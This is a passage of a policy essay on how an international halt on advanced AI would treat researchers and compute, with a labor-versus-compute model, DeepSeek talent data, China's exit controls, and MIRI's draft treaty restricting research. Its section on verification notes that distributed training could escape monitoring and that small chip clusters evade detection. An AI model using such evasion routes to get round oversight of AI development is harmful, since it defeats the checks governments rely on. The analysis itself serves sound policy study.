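AI that does research changes what a government would achieve by removing people or chips. Whitfill and Wu's model treats research labor as the sum of human researchers and AI researchers, where the number of AI researchers depends on the compute available to run them:

research labor = people + (algorithm quality × compute for running AI ÷ compute needed per AI researcher)

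If AI supplies 26 percent of research labor and people supply the other 74 percent, losing half the people cuts labor by 37 percent, and losing half the compute cuts it by 13 percent. If AI supplies 90 percent, losing half the people cuts labor by 5 percent, and losing half the compute cuts it by 45 percent. The two losses are equal when AI supplies half the labor.

The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's estimate of the work that Claude led, which differs from a share of labor. Claude also helped with most of the other tasks, and some of the tasks it led may have been easy. The figure is a convenient starting point for the arithmetic, but it does not measure how much Anthropic depends on its staff.

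A more serious omission is the compute that researchers need for experiments. One simple way to include it is to use an elasticity of 1, midway between easy substitution and none:

research output = labor^w × experiments^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of labor, between 0 and 1. Nobody knows its value for AI companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7 for research in general, because labor accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. AI companies spend unusually large sums on chips, so a weight of 0.5 may be more accurate for them. The table assumes that losing half the compute halves the number of experiments.

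| AI's share of labor | Loss | Cut in labor | Cut in output, w = 0.5 | Cut in output, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | Half the people | 37% | 21% | 28% |
| 26% | Half the compute | 13% | 34% | 26% |
| 90% | Half the people | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 90% | Half the compute | 45% | 48% | 47% |

When AI does 26 percent of the labor, people appear almost three times as important as compute in the simple sum. Once experiments are counted, losing people and losing compute do about equal damage at a weight of 0.7, and losing compute is clearly worse at 0.5. When AI does 90 percent of the labor, compute matters far more in every version. The case for hardware limits therefore grows stronger as AI does more of the research, whichever weight is right. For today's companies, whether people or compute matters more depends on the weight, which nobody has measured well.

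The formula also treats people and AI as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. If the last 10 percent of the work were choosing research directions and AI could not do it, losing half the people who did could slow research by much more than 5 percent.

The people and chips a company loses are also unlikely to be average. A company short of chips could keep its research going by serving fewer customers. One that lost half its staff might keep its best researchers by paying them more, or lose them first because they had the best offers. Better algorithms would gradually make up for lost compute by letting the remaining chips run more AI researchers. The table shows only the immediate effect, so it omits all of this.

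### Published methods and open-weight models

A government can't recall a method once its inventors have published it. The Transformer made the largest contribution that Gundlach and colleagues could identify, and its design has been public since 2017, so a country could use it without hiring the inventors. Zippe's progress reports from Virginia, which are still public, had a similar effect for the centrifuge.

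Training a very large model probably also takes tacit knowledge, such as how to recognize early that a run costing millions of dollars is going wrong. No study has measured how much tacit knowledge AI work requires, or how long a capable new team would need to acquire it. *When AI builds itself* suggests that AI may already be supplying some of this knowledge. When tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic began to crash, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

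Open-weight models transfer more capability than publications do because they provide the finished product. Anyone can download and copy the trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users don't have to repeat the training, so they avoid its expense and don't need most of the expertise it took. A stored copy of a model will work just as well in twenty years, whereas a nuclear weapons designer's skill fades without practice and is lost at death unless someone else has learned it.

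As open-weight models get better at research, anyone who downloads one will also get some of the labor needed to build the next model. If an open-weight model matched Opus 5.5 on TasteVal's problems, any group with enough chips could plan small experiments about as well as the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited. Dispersing a country's researchers would then remove less of its capability. The model would still need chips to run, and many more to do the work of a large research staff, so hardware would be the part of the capability a government could still withhold.

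## Retaining, dispersing or redirecting AI researchers

If governments agreed to stop or slow the development of advanced AI, they would have to decide what should happen to the people developing it. A limit on chips would not determine whether researchers stayed with their companies, joined other employers, moved abroad or took up work that the agreement still allowed.

### Who the researchers are

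In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated how many people this might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. Their report includes a draft treaty to prevent such AI.

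They added up the contributors that six developers had listed for recent models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. The total was 2,708. Anthropic and xAI publish too little detail to include, so the authors put the technical staff of all the leading companies at about 5,000. They also estimated narrower and wider groups:

| Group | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People whom David Luan, head of an Amazon AI laboratory, would trust to develop a leading model | under 150 |
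| People critical to developing the most advanced AI | hundreds |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | about 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | about 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and chip-equipment companies | about 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions |

The first figure is one manager's opinion, and contributor lists can include people who did little of the research. Still, the smaller groups are comparable to the 1,000 to 2,000 Soviet bomb designers that Cochran and Paine counted. An intelligence agency could track 5,000 people, but not everyone who has taken an online machine learning course.

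AI researchers are also easier to identify than weapons scientists were. American officials arrived in Baghdad in 2004 knowing little about who had worked on weapons, but anyone can read the author list of a DeepSeek paper. A company that wanted to hide its staff could quickly change that by leaving their names off its papers.

In April 2025, Johnston and Zegart used those author lists to trace the careers of DeepSeek's researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026, covering seven papers with 356 authors. Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The same was true of 10 of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers.

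The first study also found a key team of 31. If each study defined the team as everyone credited on every paper it covered, the two teams must be the same people, since anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five. DeepSeek would then have kept its core group, or at least their work, through April 2026.

Among DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart see this as evidence that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But they studied only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so Chinese researchers who settled in the United States would mostly be missing. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still in the country. The DeepSeek data are better evidence that China can now train leading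 researchers at home, which means visas and foreign job offers would reach only some of them.

### Keeping researchers in place

China appears to have gone furthest in restricting AI researchers' movements. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. In September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. China already had similar limits on nuclear scientists, as Wu (2026) notes in *Exit Controls on China's AI and Chip Talent Grow Ever Wider*, an article for the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

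Bloomberg's anonymous sources described a permit system rather than a complete ban. According to an earlier Newtalk article, it was unclear whether the families of all restricted staff needed permits. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes published regulations, in force since September 15, that allow exit bans for people who violate technology export rules. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, warned that the offenses "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

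Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later made Meta undo. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarized Bloomberg's report, one side effect may be that researchers with international ambitions leave early in their careers, presumably before the authorities think them important enough to restrict.

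These controls protect China's AI industry from foreign competitors and so preserve its capability, much as Saddam Hussein's state companies preserved Iraq's. Under an international halt, the same permits could keep researchers from moving to a country outside the agreement. They would do little to stop researchers from advising such a country from home. Remote help is more practical in AI than in bomb-building, because much AI work consists of writing code and interpreting experiments that run on distant computers.

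MIRI's draft would let companies keep running existing models, so many researchers could stay to maintain them. That would be cheap and would avoid mass layoffs, but the teams would be ready to resume development. MIRI acknowledges that a country with working AI chips might be able to break out of the agreement quickly. An intact research team would make breaking out even faster.

Some employment contracts also limit movement through non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce these clauses against ordinary employees. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year in Britain and had kept paying staff during that time. The Soviet "cooling off" period for German scientists had the same purpose but failed with Zippe, because Western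 research was still behind what he knew. An AI researcher's knowledge probably loses more value in a year, since rivals may find equivalent methods in the meantime.

Visa rules affect where researchers settle. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States. China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates the following month. During a halt, visas would be most useful for attracting researchers from countries that had refused to join, as the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act tried to do with weapons experts. To do this, the United States would have to make it easier for those researchers to come.

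### Researchers who leave

AI researchers already change employers far more freely than weapons scientists could. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had reason to exaggerate. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and two of OpenAI's most senior technical leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start companies. Murati's company raised $2 billion in 2025, but some of its co-founders then left for Meta or returned to OpenAI.

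Each of these moves weakened one team and strengthened or created another. Western governments feared the dispersal of Soviet scientists because a few might reach a hostile state. In AI, dispersal has also added new competitors, so on its own it may speed up development. It would reduce capability more reliably if a halt closed the other leading laboratories too. A researcher who then joined a bank would lack the colleagues and computers needed for the old work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews suggest that even very good weapons designers depend on colleagues to catch their mistakes.

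Some researchers leave because they think the work is too dangerous. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then left the industry in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that can improve itself. Others had resigned with similar warnings. This time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

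Public attention to AI risk then rose sharply, as *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The resignation was only part of the cause, because the heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown in the same days.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He writes that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who feared that AI might spiral out of control but kept working, hoping to make their part of it as safe as possible. Bengio also rejects the companies' argument that they must win because a rival company, or China, would behave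 worse.

The obvious objection is that the most cautious employees restrain a company from inside, and their replacements may be less willing to speak up. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Some evidence also suggests that internal checks can work. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and its safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters). If the people who design such tests leave, a company could delay its next model for lack of proper testing, or release it after weaker tests.

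A single resignation removes little of a company's safety expertise and can attract wide attention, so Coxon's decision is easier to defend than a mass departure. Support from colleagues who stayed also made his warning harder to dismiss. An international halt would need people like them to remain inside companies. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers to be among the best ways to discover secret projects, and someone who has resigned cannot report what a company does next.

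### Moving researchers to other work

Bengio wants the people who leave to work on safety elsewhere. In *Introducing LawZero* he announced a nonprofit laboratory that would put safety ahead of commercial goals, and by October 2026 Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it. Researchers can also join public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government and has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

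A joint international laboratory would be a larger step. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common model, and its founders hoped in the 1950s to keep European physicists from leaving for America. Governments that shared an AI laboratory would know who worked there and could see much of their work. They would also keep the experts in practice and teach each member country's staff what the others knew. MIRI's draft reserves a jointly monitored development project for the end of a halt, after researchers have shown that they can make advanced AI safe.

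Safety research can make AI more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly so that AI would do what people wanted. The technique later helped turn language models into useful products such as ChatGPT.

LawZero's main project could have a similar effect. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, which introduces an interview with him, describes a system meant to make honest predictions instead of pursuing goals. Bengio now believes he can turn it into a capable agent, and that the design might be both more capable and more honest than existing ones. That would give companies a reason to adopt it, but it would also mean LawZero had found a new way to build powerful AI. Critics worry instead that leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the design will arrive too late to matter.

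A redirection program would therefore have to judge projects by what they might produce as well as by their stated purpose. The State Department did this when it rejected the proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites. This is harder in AI, because a method that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. For most researchers, work on specific applications such as drug discovery may be a safer choice than safety research on the most advanced models.

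### Proposals to restrict research

MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as chips. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also limits research because MIRI estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. Without those limits, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

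Four kinds of research would come under restriction:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training AI across scattered computers, which could escape monitoring;
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

An international body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Governments would also have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work. AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

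To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do the forbidden work, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. The proposal cites the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but the ISTC knew little about what its grantees did when it was not paying them, which was most of the year.

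Scher's later paper examines 28 ways to verify research limits, including sting operations and AI programs that check companies' code for forbidden experiments. It also cites a study by Peter Barnett, one of Scher's colleagues, which found that developers had used less computing power than eight H100s provide to work out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. MIRI's draft would leave groups twice that size unmonitored, so much of the enforcement would depend on watching people.

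Testing new methods at full scale takes far more chips, which inspectors could find more easily. Scher also expects the law itself to deter most researchers and investors and guesses that effort on advanced AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

Even a fall that large might not slow progress in proportion. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work five times as fast to double the pace of progress. If the same relationship held for cuts, losing 90 percent of research labor would still leave progress at about 37 percent of its former pace, as long as the remaining researchers kept all their chips. This is a large extrapolation from a rough guess, but it supports MIRI's case for limiting chips and research together.

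A more basic enforcement problem is that the draft would require consensus on an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to inspect a suspected secret site. Unless negotiators changed that rule, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that nobody can refuse, but no member has ever used it.

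Interviews could also help the interviewer's government learn which foreign researchers are worth recruiting. Russian deputies raised a similar objection to the ISTC's audits in 1993. MIRI's draft would let the researcher's own government oversee the interview. This might prevent an open attempt at recruitment, but it would also make it harder for a whistleblower to speak.

The objections based on freedom of inquiry are at least as serious. A ban on teaching and publishing could cover ordinary university courses, depending on where officials drew the line. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default since 1946, but its Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979, the government dropped the best-known case, against a magazine that planned to publish an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. An authoritarian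 government could also use a register of AI researchers against its critics.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge these dangers and agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that an AI race is a greater threat to freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of an overwhelmingly powerful technology. This may persuade readers who share their estimate of the risk, but those who think such AI is distant or manageable have much less reason to accept police powers over scientists. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could misuse some of the checks for political repression, and China's new exit rules show how broadly a government can write such powers.

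### How far the comparison with weapons scientists holds

| | Former Soviet weapons scientists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000–20,000 core researchers in Russia | About 5,000 technical staff at leading companies |
| Pay | About $100 a month in the mid-1990s | Often over $1 million a year, mostly in shares |
| Secrecy | Secret work, often in closed cities | Trade secrets, but many published names and methods |
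| Employer | The state | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian demand | Little for bomb design | Very high |
| Skills | Five to ten years to train, useful for decades | Methods change within months |

The comparison is weakest on pay. By October 2025 the ISTC had spent an average of about $17,600 in total on each scientist it supported. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That would cover the ISTC's average spending on 85 scientists. Matching those awards for 5,000 people would cost $7.5 billion a year, five times what the ISTC had spent in its history.

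A government would not have to match AI researchers' high salaries, because a halt would close the jobs that paid them and a grant would only have to compete with legal work elsewhere. Supporting all 5,000 people at $300,000 each would still cost $1.5 billion a year, but most would not need the money because, unlike a bomb designer in Sarov, they have skills that other industries want. Public money could therefore go mainly to the few hundred people a secret project would most want to hire.

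Pay alone could not keep even that group from being recruited. Many governments could afford to offer $10 million each to 31 people, the size of DeepSeek's key team, for a total of $310 million. A halt would have to rely on the barriers that kept most Soviet scientists from selling their skills, such as family, loyalty and law. Those barriers might be weaker in AI, where many researchers have already moved abroad once and some believe their work will benefit humanity. But researchers who fear advanced AI might refuse to help a secret project at any price.

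Private employment also limits what a government can do. Russia could assign weapons designers to a civilian project at their own institute, whereas the American government cannot reassign OpenAI's staff, though it can forbid their work or fund other work. Companies would have a strong financial motive to keep their best people ready to resume when a halt ended.

AI skills seem to go out of date much faster than weapons skills, mainly because other researchers keep finding better methods. If everyone stopped, the last methods in use would remain the best available, and someone who had left the field for five years would still know them. A halt might therefore have to keep researchers in other work for more than a few years. Their practical judgment would fade, as it did among weapons designers during the pause in testing, but saved code, published papers and existing AI models would help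 them recover it.

### Preparing for layoffs

The most useful lesson from the weapons programs is to have money and staff ready before layoffs begin. The ISTC took two years to make its first grants, and the Baghdad center never received most of its funding. An AI halt would leave even less time, because a dismissed researcher could have a foreign offer within days. Smallwood and Liimatainen's proposals for a reserve fund and a team of experts on call would suit AI well. The fund would need a list of approved civilian projects, or it would have the same problem as the Baghdad center, where most members received a stipend but no work.

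Fair treatment would matter for AI researchers too, though their grievance would probably be lost wealth rather than lost pay. In South Africa, 16 former employees threatened to sell secrets after receiving a few weeks' or months' severance pay. Many AI researchers could go without a salary for years, but they hold shares in companies whose value depends on building better models, and a halt could suddenly wipe out most of that wealth. Full compensation would be very expensive and hard to defend to taxpayers. Governments could instead offer a limited payment in return for a promise not to do the forbidden work, paid in yearly installments so that people had a continuing reason to keep the promise.

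Researchers would also need to know exactly what the law forbade. Former South African weapons staff disagreed about whether they could discuss their work at all, and rules for AI would be harder to write because permitted and forbidden research use similar methods. Under MIRI's draft, an agency in each country would tell researchers which work was restricted, and an international body would answer questions about the limits. The national agencies should judge their success by where people actually work. The American programs in Russia counted everyone they had paid, which did not show where those people worked.

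A program for researchers would also do the most good early. Scher points out that secret AI research now needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI could do the experts' work.
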